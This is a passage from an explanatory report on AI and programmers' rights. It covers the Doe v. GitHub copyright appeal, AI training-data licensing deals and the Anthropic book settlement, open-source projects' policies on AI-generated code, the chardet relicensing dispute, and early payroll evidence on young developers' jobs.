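Tigar followed the western courts and dismissed the claim for good on 24 June 2024. He found that the programmers had given no example of Copilot copying their work identically, even though they had tried prompting it to do so. They argued that GitHub's duplicate filter proved that Copilot could copy verbatim, since otherwise there would be nothing to filter. Tigar answered that the filter did not make Copilot more likely to reproduce these particular programmers' code. The Carlini study did not persuade him either, since it had found that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations".

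Programmers have to find exact copies of their own code in Copilot's output, but they can't see what it suggests to other people. They can only prompt it themselves, and then the companies can say that the prompting caused the match.

### The appeal

Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal on this question before the rest of the case ended. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in December 2024 to hear the appeal, heard argument in February 2026 and ruled on 16 September 2026. Weld (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims*, reports that the companies had asked the court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that the programmers alleged only hypothetical injuries.

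In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote for three judges who accepted that there was a substantial risk of injury, enough to let the programmers bring the claim. But the judges upheld its dismissal. They held that, by the programmers' own account, Copilot creates a new work that never had copyright information, rather than removing that information from an existing copy.

The court put less weight than Tigar on how closely the two pieces of code match and more on whether anyone removed copyright management information (CMI). According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the court held that it isn't enough to point to similar code that lacks the CMI. The programmers also had to allege facts showing that someone took it out. Similarly, someone who writes out a chapter of a book from memory may infringe copyright, but they haven't removed the title page. CCIA, a trade group for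 technology companies that had filed a brief on GitHub's side, acknowledges that close similarity can still be evidence of removal, so the ruling gives AI companies a strong defence but not immunity.

The reasoning may be hard to accept for a programmer whose function comes back word for word, because her name was lost somewhere between the file OpenAI trained on and Copilot's answer. According to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026), the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, argued that the companies stripped the information both when they trained the model and when it produced code. The judges refused to consider the argument about training because the programmers had not raised it properly in time. Whether a company breaks the law by deleting licence notices while it prepares training data therefore remains open in the Ninth Circuit.

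The ruling pleased some people who normally speak up for programmers. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had also filed a brief, Mullin (2026) called it "a big win" for programmers in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. The foundation and CCIA both worry that a duty to credit anything similar would apply to ordinary people as well as AI companies. If resemblance alone were enough, thousands of programmers who have written the one-line `isEven` function would owe credit to a textbook they had never opened. Free-software developers had been divided since the lawsuit began. Corbet (2022), in *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, noted that some of them welcomed it but doubted that it would lead to good results.

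The Ninth Circuit's decision binds only courts in its own western territory, and *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) had described a growing split among trial courts over section 1202 and language models. But within a day of the decision, on 17 September, Anthropic cited it in trying to defeat a similar claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

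### What the contract claims could still win

The appeal didn't cover the two contract claims, so they survived it. The licence claim is arguably closer to the original grievance, since it concerns whether the companies kept to the terms on which people shared their code. It is also worth much less money. In 2024 Tigar ruled out punitive damages and any order for the companies to hand over their profits from the alleged breach. That would leave the programmers' own losses, which are hard to put a figure on when a stranger uses free code without naming its author. A court order requiring credit in future might matter more to the programmers.

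GitHub may also have permission to use the code that is separate from the licence offered to everybody else. Anyone who uploads code to GitHub accepts its terms of service, and the paper hosted by the Free Software Foundation concludes that those terms may allow GitHub to use the code. This argument would be weaker for code uploaded by someone other than its author, because a student who posts Haverbeke's exercises, for example, can't give GitHub rights that only Haverbeke has.

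The MIT licence requires its notice to be included with any substantial portion of the software. Six distinctive lines might count as a substantial portion of a small library, but probably not of a huge program. If the model has only learned a general technique, it is difficult to identify any copy that would need the notice.

### The filter, the references and the missing credit

GitHub argues that training on public code is lawful, that Copilot seldom quotes that code, and that whoever uses its output is responsible for it. In a 2022 message to a customer, GitHub compared training to the way people have always learned from copyrighted works, and said that authors who publish their work generally can't forbid this. The comparison doesn't justify leaving out the author's name when Copilot reproduces a passage verbatim, and GitHub built two tools for those cases.

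GitHub added the duplicate filter in 2022. When a user turns it on, Copilot compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. This reduces copying, though imperfectly, as Davis found. It doesn't help programmers get credit, because users have nothing to credit when a suggestion is hidden. The programmers complained that GitHub gave the choice to users but not to the people who wrote the code, who can't ask Copilot to block matches with their work for everyone.

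Code referencing, which GitHub announced in August 2023, comes closer to what they wanted. It searches billions of files in 10 to 20 milliseconds and shows the user any matching code, the repositories that contain it and the licence of each. The 2021 study had proposed a very similar feature so that users could give "credit where credit is due". The developer can then add the author's name and the licence text, or write the function another way.

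But she has to do that herself, and she may not learn whom to credit. Most of the recitations in GitHub's study appeared in more than a hundred files. A list of repositories shows where the code is now, not who wrote it first, and some of the copies may carry the wrong licence or none. If Copilot has altered the code so much that the search finds no match, she gets no notice.

Neither tool credits developers for the use of their code in training. Even by GitHub's highest figure for how often suggestions match public code, about 99% contain no match long enough for it to count, and those suggestions are what make Copilot worth paying for. If the model learned to handle dates partly from a maintainer's library but never repeats her lines, she will not appear in any list of references. She wants credit for what the model learned from her code, but her licence may not entitle her to it.

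## Forum answers, papers and books licensed for training

GitHub and OpenAI made no deal with the programmers whose public code trained Copilot. AI companies have sometimes paid for other kinds of writing, but the money usually went to the platform or publisher that held the archive. The writers may want consent (a chance to refuse before a company uses their work), credit (their name kept on it) or payment (some of the money). Getting one doesn't guarantee the others. A forum can promise credit without asking for consent, and a court settlement can pay for a book years after a company copied it.

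### Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI

Stack Overflow (2024) announced on 6 May 2024 that OpenAI would get access to its archive, which then held more than 59 million questions and answers. OpenAI could use the material to improve its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Stack Overflow to provide coding knowledge for OpenAI models* (2024), ChatGPT would also be able to look up relevant posts while answering a coding question. In return, Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to develop its own AI product. The announcement did not include a price.

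OpenAI promised to credit "the Stack Overflow community" inside ChatGPT. This is easy when ChatGPT looks up a post, because it can link to the page where the author's name appears. It is much harder when the model answers from what it learned in training, because the answer doesn't come from any single post, and crediting the whole community doesn't name any of its members.

Contributors had published their answers under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt a post, even commercially, without asking or paying. Whoever shares the post must name the author, link to the licence, say whether they changed anything, and release any adaptation on the same terms. Authors cannot withdraw the permission later. Stack Overflow's terms of service separately give the company a permanent right to use posts commercially.

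Stack Overflow, then, probably didn't legally need to ask its contributors for permission again. Their stronger complaint was about credit, the licence's main requirement, but it has the same problem as the programmers' licence claim in *Doe v. GitHub*. A licence is needed only for uses that copyright law would otherwise forbid. If training is fair use, OpenAI can train on an answer without relying on the licence, so it doesn't have to meet the licence's conditions.

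Many contributors cared less about the legal position than about their answers being put to a new use. They had written them unpaid to help other programmers, and nobody had asked whether they also wanted to help OpenAI. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* noted that Stack Overflow had earlier banned answers written by ChatGPT because they contained frequent errors. OpenAI could therefore train on contributors' answers even though contributors could not post ChatGPT's answers on the site.

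Some Stack Overflow users tried to remove their answers in protest at the site's deal with OpenAI. One wrote, "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one", according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* identified another as Ben, a designer at Epic Games. The site would not let him delete popular posts, so he replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the originals and suspended him for seven days.

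The moderators told protesters that posts "become part of the collective efforts of others", in an email quoted by Parmar, a reporter for the security news site BleepingComputer. Bilic Arar reports in *Do not delete* that the site also considered the deletions a significant disruption. The site had a fair point, because other people had edited and commented on those answers, and a programmer with the same bug years later would find a protest message instead of the fix. But if the archive is a collective effort, it's harder to explain why the company could sell access to it without consulting the contributors. Defacing answers would have achieved little, since Stack Overflow had long offered its archive as a public download and others already held copies.

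Stack Overflow said that its partnership with OpenAI would let it keep investing in features for the community and would give OpenAI's users vetted, accurate answers. The company probably also needed new income, because people were asking far fewer questions on the site.

### How much of the decline is due to AI

According to its public database, the site received roughly 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, about 108,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 26,000 in December 2024. The monthly number had therefore fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT's release. Programmers could already find answers to many common questions, moderators closed duplicates, and newcomers often complained of hostility.

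The earlier decline averaged about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would have received around 94,000 questions in December 2024. The old trend accounts for about 14,000 of the 82,000 monthly questions lost after November 2022, or roughly a sixth. This calculation is rough because the earlier decline was uneven and December is a quiet month, but the drop after ChatGPT's release is too large for either to explain.

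In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. A general loss of interest in online forums would have reduced activity on those sites too, so ChatGPT probably caused most of the gap.

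The licensing deal came a year and a half after ChatGPT, when the site's decline was already steep. Some contributors left because of the deal, but the monthly totals don't distinguish them from people who started asking a chatbot instead. The loss was odd for those who stayed, because their answers had helped train the product that was drawing users away from the site.

### Academic papers sold to Microsoft

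Taylor & Francis, the academic publisher that owns Routledge, made its deal with Microsoft more quietly. Its parent company, Informa, disclosed it to investors in a May 2024 trading update. Microsoft would pay more than $10 million for initial access, about 1.3% of Taylor & Francis's 2023 revenue, and undisclosed sums over the next three years.

Authors told The Bookseller's *Academic authors 'shocked' after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research* that the publisher had not informed them, offered them a way to refuse or promised them any extra money. Ruth Alison Clemens, a lecturer in modern English literature, found out by word of mouth. She pointed out that an opt-out would be of no use to authors who didn't know about the deal. When The Bookseller asked whether authors could opt out and whether the publisher had told them, a spokesman declined to comment further. One Routledge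 author, writing in TAA's *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (2024), "would never have agreed to this usage" had the original contract mentioned it. (TAA is the Textbook and Academic Authors Association.)

The publisher could act alone because of the contracts academics sign. In a typical contract for a novel, the author grants the publisher certain rights and keeps the rest. Educational contracts often transfer the whole copyright and leave authors only the rights the contract specifically gives them, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026). Journals commonly ask for a similar transfer or an exclusive licence. An academic who signed such a form in 2005 gave a kind of consent, but she could not have foreseen that her work would be licensed for AI training.

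Taylor & Francis said that the deal would help make AI systems more relevant and accurate, that it limited word-for-word reproduction, and that authors would receive royalties according to their contracts. The assurance about royalties is worth something to book authors but may be worth nothing to journal authors, who usually earn no royalties. Informa said that it and Microsoft agreed on the importance of detailed citations, which is not a promise to provide them.

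Wiley said in 2024 that it expected $44 million from AI licensing and that authors had no opt-out. Cambridge University Press instead asked its authors to opt in before it licensed their work, so a large academic publisher can evidently seek permission. Asking takes time, and many authors won't reply, so the publisher has fewer works to license. The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, objected to publishers signing AI licensing deals without consulting authors.

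### Training on books and keeping pirated books

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in San Francisco over copies of books it had not licensed. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company added at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

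In 2024 Anthropic wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. It then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled separately on three things the company had done:

- Training models on the books was fair use, because it served a very different purpose from reading them.
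- Scanning the printed books it had bought was fair use too, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and stayed inside the company.
- Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, whether or not Anthropic later trained on some of them.

On training, the authors argued that Anthropic had copied the creative quality of their writing and would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books, but the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users any infringing text. He wrote that evidence of infringing output would have made it a different case. The programmers suing GitHub, by contrast, do complain about output.

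The authors also said that free training would deprive them of a new market for selling licences to AI companies. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. If he is right, an AI company needs a lawfully obtained copy but not the author's permission to train. Stack Overflow and Taylor & Francis would then be selling convenient access, fresh material and freedom from lawsuits. The order also allows a company to buy a second-hand book and train on it without paying the author.

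Rights holders dispute this part of the decision. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup dealt too quickly with market harm, one of the four factors US courts weigh in fair use cases. He was one trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed his reasoning because the parties settled.

### What the $1.5 billion pays for

After the ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. The law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 books eventually on the settlement's list, the total would range from about $362 million to $72 billion. In late August 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

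Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 after considering more than 50 objections. Some authors thought the sum far too low. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), she answered that $3,000 was four times the legal minimum, that a trial might have left authors with nothing, and that a very large verdict might not have survived a constitutional challenge. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, found authors who still considered the sum small compensation for the continuing threat from AI.

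The money settles claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied the books up to 25 August 2025, though it is often described as payment for training. It gives the company no licence for the future, and authors can still sue over anything Claude produces. Anthropic must also destroy the files from the two pirate libraries. The company says neither collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. The 2025 order found that Anthropic had trained some models on parts of those collections, but both statements can be true if it never released those models commercially.

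The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement covered only books in the copies of Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror that Anthropic downloaded. Each book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. These rules excluded journal articles and many foreign, self-published and academic books that nobody had registered. The excluded authors keep their claims, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) points out, but would have to bring their own lawsuits. If they didn't register in time, US law also generally denies them the fixed damages that made this case so expensive for Anthropic.

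Owners claimed 449,731 of the listed books, a very high take-up for a class action. Only 350 owners opted out, covering 1,802 books, or about 0.4% of the list (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). Opting out preserved their right to sue Anthropic separately but couldn't remove a book from a model.

### Dividing the money

By September 2026 Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion plus interest into the Bartz v. Anthropic settlement fund. After lawyers' fees, expenses and a reserve, about $991 million was left for the first round of payments, or $2,203.56 a book, according to class counsel's *Status Report* (2026). The last $450 million, less the remaining fees, should add about $930 a book before interest, for a total of a little over $3,100.

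The lawyers had promised the first payments by 15 November. The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, later gave the week of 23 November instead, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on 28 November that payments had started to arrive. Anthropic must make its final payment by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a large enough funding event. Its stock-market listing has triggered the 30-day deadline, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), a post on a writing-software company's site.

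Few authors keep the whole sum, because the settlement covers everyone who owned the relevant rights when Anthropic downloaded the book, and that usually includes the publisher. For trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the money evenly by default, which gives each about $1,102 from the first payment.

Educational books have no default split between author and publisher. Where the contract doesn't mention lawsuits, many publishers have applied its royalty rate, so an author on a 10% royalty would get about $220 from the first payment and the publisher about $1,983. Amy Lupold Bair, who writes guidebooks on blogging and family life online, objected that her publisher wanted to leave her, "the author whose entire work was stolen", with 10%, according to The Next Web's *Authors say publishers want a cut of Anthropic's payout, the NYT reports*. Wiley, which published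 two of her books, said that allocations for educational titles follow each contract.

Poor records caused other disputes. The crime writer April Henry found HarperCollins listed as part-owner of a novel whose rights had returned to her in 2007. She uploaded a letter proving it, and the system then assigned her the full amount. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, thought such claims came from out-of-date catalogues rather than an attempt by publishers to take the money. Macmillan has since reduced its claims on educational books to 50%, citing the unusual nature of the case and its own administrative burden, according to TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*. Other publishers could presumably do the same, whatever share their contracts allow them.

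### Who got consent, credit or payment

| Arrangement | Consent | Credit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow and OpenAI | A general licence to reuse posts, but no say in this deal | Promised to "the community" | No payment to contributors announced |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | Old contracts; authors say the publisher didn't ask them | No firm promise | More than $10 million to the publisher, and royalties for authors whose contracts provide them |
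| *Bartz* settlement | None before the copying | None | About $3,100 a book, usually shared with the publisher |

Authors received the most money from Anthropic, which had taken their work without anyone's permission. They had a judge's finding against the company and a law that sets damages for each work. Stack Overflow's contributors had neither, and many of them would not have wanted $20 for their answers. They would have preferred credit, which may be one reason most developers in the site's 2026 survey wanted AI to cite its sources.

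The *Bartz* settlement offers little to a programmer with a library on GitHub. Anthropic lost over books it took from pirate sites when it could have bought them, whereas the programmer lets anyone download her code. If other courts follow Alsup on training, an AI company can train on her library without asking or paying her. She would then have to rely on whatever her licence still requires when the model reproduces her code.

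## Open-source projects that refuse generated code

Since 2024, several open-source projects have refused contributions written with AI. Maintainers may be unable to stop AI companies from training on their code, but they can decide what goes into their own projects. Some object to the generated code and others to the AI companies. One project would reject an AI-written patch even if the code were perfect.

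### Gentoo's ban

Gentoo is a version of Linux whose users mostly compile programs on their own computers, using short scripts written by volunteers. On 14 April 2024, its governing council voted unanimously to forbid "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI language tools. Michał Górny, the developer who had proposed the ban, announced the vote in *AI policy approved* (2024). He based the proposal on concerns about copyright, quality and ethics.

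Górny argued that companies had trained nearly all these models on huge amounts of copyrighted material, so there was a good risk that the tools would produce something Gentoo couldn't legally use. GitHub itself found that Copilot rarely repeated long passages word for word, but a Linux distribution passes its files on to everyone who installs it, so even a rare problem can spread widely. The ruling in *Doe v. GitHub* was about missing credit, so it doesn't settle whether a project infringes copyright by publishing what a model wrote.

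On quality, Górny accepted that the tools could help a careful person, but he doubted that every contributor would be careful enough with what he called "plausibly looking bullshit". His ethical objections were mostly to the companies and the AI boom, which he blamed for wasting energy, giving employers an excuse for layoffs, and helping spammers and scammers. He wanted Gentoo to be able to call itself "made by real people".

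The ban covers Gentoo's own scripts, code, documentation and bug reports. It doesn't cover the software that Gentoo packages from other projects, so Gentoo users still run code written with AI. In March 2026 Górny raised the problem of low-quality AI content in those packages. The Gentoo Council (2026) discussed ways to let users avoid such packages, but recorded no change to the ban. It also heard that Gentoo's move from GitHub to Codeberg, a non-profit code host, was going well. Gentoo had said it planned the move mostly because GitHub kept pushing Copilot on its repositories.

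### Legal doubt at NetBSD and QEMU, people at Zig

NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, adopted a narrower rule in May 2024. The project presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", meaning that its licence is in doubt, and contributors need the core team's written approval to add it.

The QEMU project, which develops a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, had a similar worry about where generated code comes from. Its contributors must sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence, and someone who took code from a model can't be sure they have that right. Under the policy that Daniel Berrangé posted in 2025, QEMU would decline a patch if the use of AI was "either known or suspected". Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging, as long as none of its output went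 into the patch.

The policy allowed exceptions case by case. Paolo Bonzini acknowledged in *docs/code-provenance* that exceptions would not "solve the AI copyright problem". By granting one, the project would only be accepting an argument that a reasonable contributor could make.

In May 2026 Bonzini proposed relaxing the ban for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, with disclosure, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*. According to the patch's explanation, which grahamperrin reposted on a BSD forum, a blanket ban had been easy to maintain while AI output was rarely usable, but was harder to justify now that the tools had improved. This argument is about quality, although the ban had rested on legal doubt. The proposal's limits do reduce the legal risk somewhat, since a small fix or a mechanical change usually contains little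 that anyone could claim as original.

Zig, a programming language, has a stricter ban with a different purpose. It covers code, bug reports and comments, even comments that someone has only translated with AI. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation explains in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) that reviewing a newcomer's first patch is often more work than the patch is worth. The project reviews it anyway, betting that the newcomer will become a trusted regular contributor. Cro thinks this is a poor bet when a model wrote the patch, even if the code is flawless, because the review teaches the newcomer little.

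Zig may already have missed out on a speed improvement because of its ban on generated code. The makers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, changed their own version of Zig so that Bun compiled four times as fast. They said that, because of the ban, they had no plans to offer the change to Zig. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, adds that a Zig developer gave separate technical reasons for not accepting the patch.

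### Linux and Debian

The Linux kernel accepts AI-written code if a person reviews it, signs for it and takes full responsibility. The kernel's first policy on the subject came with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). An AI agent may not sign the Developer Certificate of Origin. Contributors must also add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model.

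The Linux kernel's tag for AI-assisted changes didn't last the year. In July Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed shortening it to "LLM" because naming models gave their makers free advertising. Corbet (2026) noted in *coding-assistants* that at least one maintainer was removing the tags anyway. Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement because the data was unreliable and its purpose was unclear. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October about 10% of 18,533 changes in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Sasha Levin, who had originally pushed for a written policy, proposed removing the tag. By early November the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer called for the tag.

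The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still ask contributors which tools they used and for what, and let maintainers reject generated code outright. The kernel's developers agreed that this information could go in the cover letter sent with a patch, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Reviewers would then see it, but it wouldn't appear in the permanent record of changes. The rules have become stricter about testing, and by September they required an AI assistant that finds a bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and let a human send it.

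Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, voted on generated code in August 2026. More than 400 of its 1,045 developers ranked eight proposals and "none of the above". Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the number who preferred each proposal to "none of the above".

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Same standards for all work, disclosure encouraged (won) | 281 | 126 |
| Avoid AI where practical, disclosure voluntary | 276 | 133 |
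| Allow AI on conditions, disclose significant use | 267 | 139 |
| Accept AI in Debian's own work, mark it as such | 259 | 146 |
| Avoid language models because of climate damage | 225 | 176 |
| Refuse AI output, but allow AI for research and analysis | 213 | 192 |
| Reject AI as far as practical, disclose any use | 176 | 230 |
| Ban AI-assisted contributions in Debian's Social Contract | 144 | 257 |

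The full ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed Debian's founding document, but it didn't get even a simple majority. A narrow majority preferred refusing AI output to making no statement, but that proposal lost to the winning text by 251 votes to 139. Many Debian developers evidently share some of Gentoo's objections but don't want them turned into a rule.

The supporters of the full ban also complained that AI companies' crawlers, while collecting training data, had ignored robots.txt and overloaded Debian's websites until parts of them became unreachable. They didn't name any company, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they respect robots.txt.

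### Enforcing a ban and paying for it

Reviewers usually can't prove that a contributor used AI. In the *coding-assistants* discussion on the kernel's mailing list, one developer said that people could deny using it and probably already had. A ban may therefore keep out only the AI users who are honest about it.

In *coding-assistants*, Laurent Pinchart hoped that most contributors who knew about a disclosure rule would follow it. The kernel's 10% doesn't fairly test this, because many contributors had never heard of the tag. Debian's proposed ban was explicitly a statement of intent that relied on good faith. Open-source projects already depend on good faith for much else. A maintainer can't tell whether a human contributor copied code from an employer, yet the Developer Certificate of Origin is useful because it makes clear who is responsible. Cro thinks people who call Zig's ban unenforceable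 have missed its point. Zig has plenty of would-be contributors who don't use AI, and he sees no reason to bet on those who do.

The extra work that a ban leaves to volunteers is harder to dismiss. According to Debian's winning proposal, AI could free volunteers for work that needs their judgement. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decisions on its kernel, dismissed bans on particular tools as "stupid rules" and said that developers should understand their code however they produce it. He credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. If a project refused those fixes, its developers would have to write their own or leave the bugs in place.

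But when one person saves time with AI, someone else often has to check the result. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who stepped down because poor AI-written patches were taking too much time. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) also links a growing number of contributions to the ease of generating code. Whether a ban saves volunteers' time overall probably depends on the project. The kernel has many experienced contributors who can check an agent's work before sending it, while a small project with one maintainer may mostly receive patches from strangers.

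### Chardet's new licence

A project's maintainers can also use AI to escape its licence. Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text so that programs can display it correctly. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. He left public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012, according to Willison. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and in 2021 Blanchard wrote that he would change the licence if he could.

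In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Claude had written the new code under his direction. The release kept the old name and worked with existing programs. According to a reader's summary of the release notes, it was about 30 times faster than version 6, and its accuracy on the project's tests rose from 88.2% to 98.1%.

Pilgrim reappeared within days and opened a complaint, "No right to relicense this project", on the project's page. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes both sides. Pilgrim argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

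Blanchard answered that he had started in an empty repository without access to the old source, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and then reviewed and tested every piece. A plagiarism checker found that the new version shared less than 1.3% of its structure with any earlier release, according to *The Chardet Controversy*, an article by the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker.

Some of the anger was about the name. Thousands of projects already depend on chardet, as ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* points out, and the new code inherited their trust in the old code. Corbet thinks a new library called, say, "detectchar" would have caused much less fuss. It would still have raised the same copyright question. ShiftMag also asks where the angry commenters were during the twelve years Blanchard maintained chardet alone.

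### Can a model work in a clean room?

A clean-room rewrite reproduces what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification of its behaviour. Another team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq used this method in the early 1980s to reproduce the built-in software of IBM's personal computer. Copyright protects the way someone wrote a program but not what it does, and programmers who never saw the code can't have copied it.

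Chardet 7 doesn't meet that definition. Blanchard had worked on the old code for more than a decade. Claude had almost certainly seen it in training, probably many times, because older versions of pip, Python's standard installer, included a full copy of chardet. Willison also noticed in Blanchard's published plans that Claude had looked at a file from the old project that lists character sets. The list is mostly factual, so it may matter little for copyright, but Claude's use of it is hard to reconcile with Blanchard's assurance that he worked without access to the old source.

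Blanchard's better argument is that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself". The law doesn't require a programmer to be ignorant of the original. A clean room makes it easy to prove that nobody copied anything, and without one a court has to compare the two programs.

The 1.3% figure helps Blanchard's case but is not conclusive. Corbet observes that a version of chardet translated into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also look dissimilar, yet most people would say it derived from the original. Models are good at changing the style and layout of code, which can fool a similarity checker. American courts can compare how programs are organised as well as how they are worded, after setting aside whatever the task itself dictates. The gains in speed and accuracy do support Blanchard, since a disguised copy would probably have performed about as well as the old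 version.

A more careful developer could have one agent session write a specification from the old code and another write the program from that specification. That would keep the old code out of the second session's prompt, but the model might still have memorized it in training. A real clean room would need a model that had never been trained on the library, and AI companies' summaries of their training data aren't detailed enough to confirm that. The method would therefore be more convincing for copying closed software, whose source code the model has probably never seen, than for copying open-source libraries like chardet.

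Even a successful rewrite may not give the new licence much force. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) describes a dilemma. If the new code derives from the old, releasing it under the MIT licence violates the LGPL. If a machine created it, there may be no copyright to license. The paper leaves out a third possibility, that Blanchard's design and editing earned him copyright in parts of the code. If they didn't, he loses little, because the MIT licence allows nearly everything.

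Copyleft projects have much more to lose, because they rely on copyright to make others share their changes. LPAR accuses the kernel's developers of making the GPL unenforceable by no longer recording which code a model wrote. That overstates the damage, since copyright still protects the decades of kernel code that people wrote. The chardet case is a more direct threat. Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, and if it does, others can try to relicense any copyleft library the same way.

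### What better models would change

Better models would remove much of the objection to the quality of generated code, and QEMU's proposal shows that this objection is already weakening as models improve. Reviewers would still have the burden of reading a large number of patches, even if the patches were good.

The copyright objection is harder to resolve. Developers could train a model to repeat less of its training data, but a contributor still wouldn't know where the model's code came from. Training a model only on code whose authors had agreed to it would help more than making it more capable, and so would a clear court ruling. More capable models make the problem worse for copyleft authors, because they make it easier to rewrite a library and drop its licence.

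Most of Górny's ethical objections would also apply to better models. A more efficient model might waste less energy, but a more capable one gives employers a better excuse for layoffs. Gentoo's council reserved the right to reconsider the ban for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns, but better code would resolve only the quality concern.

Zig's ban on AI is meant to attract new people to maintain the project. As long as Zig needs those people, the reason for the ban holds however good the generated code is. An agent that could maintain Zig for years without them would undermine that reason.

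## Fear of job loss, payroll records and layoffs

Companies have hired inexperienced programmers for much the same reason that Zig reviews newcomers' patches. A junior's first year of work may not be worth her salary, but she learns from it and her employer benefits later. If an agent can fix the small bugs that companies used to give to juniors, hiring a junior looks less worthwhile.

Most developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said that AI did not threaten their jobs. Employment records broadly support them, except that the number of programmers in their early twenties has fallen sharply in the United States. Economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI.

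### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers, even after accounting for how each firm was doing. Employment of software developers in that age group fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Sivan that quotes the study.

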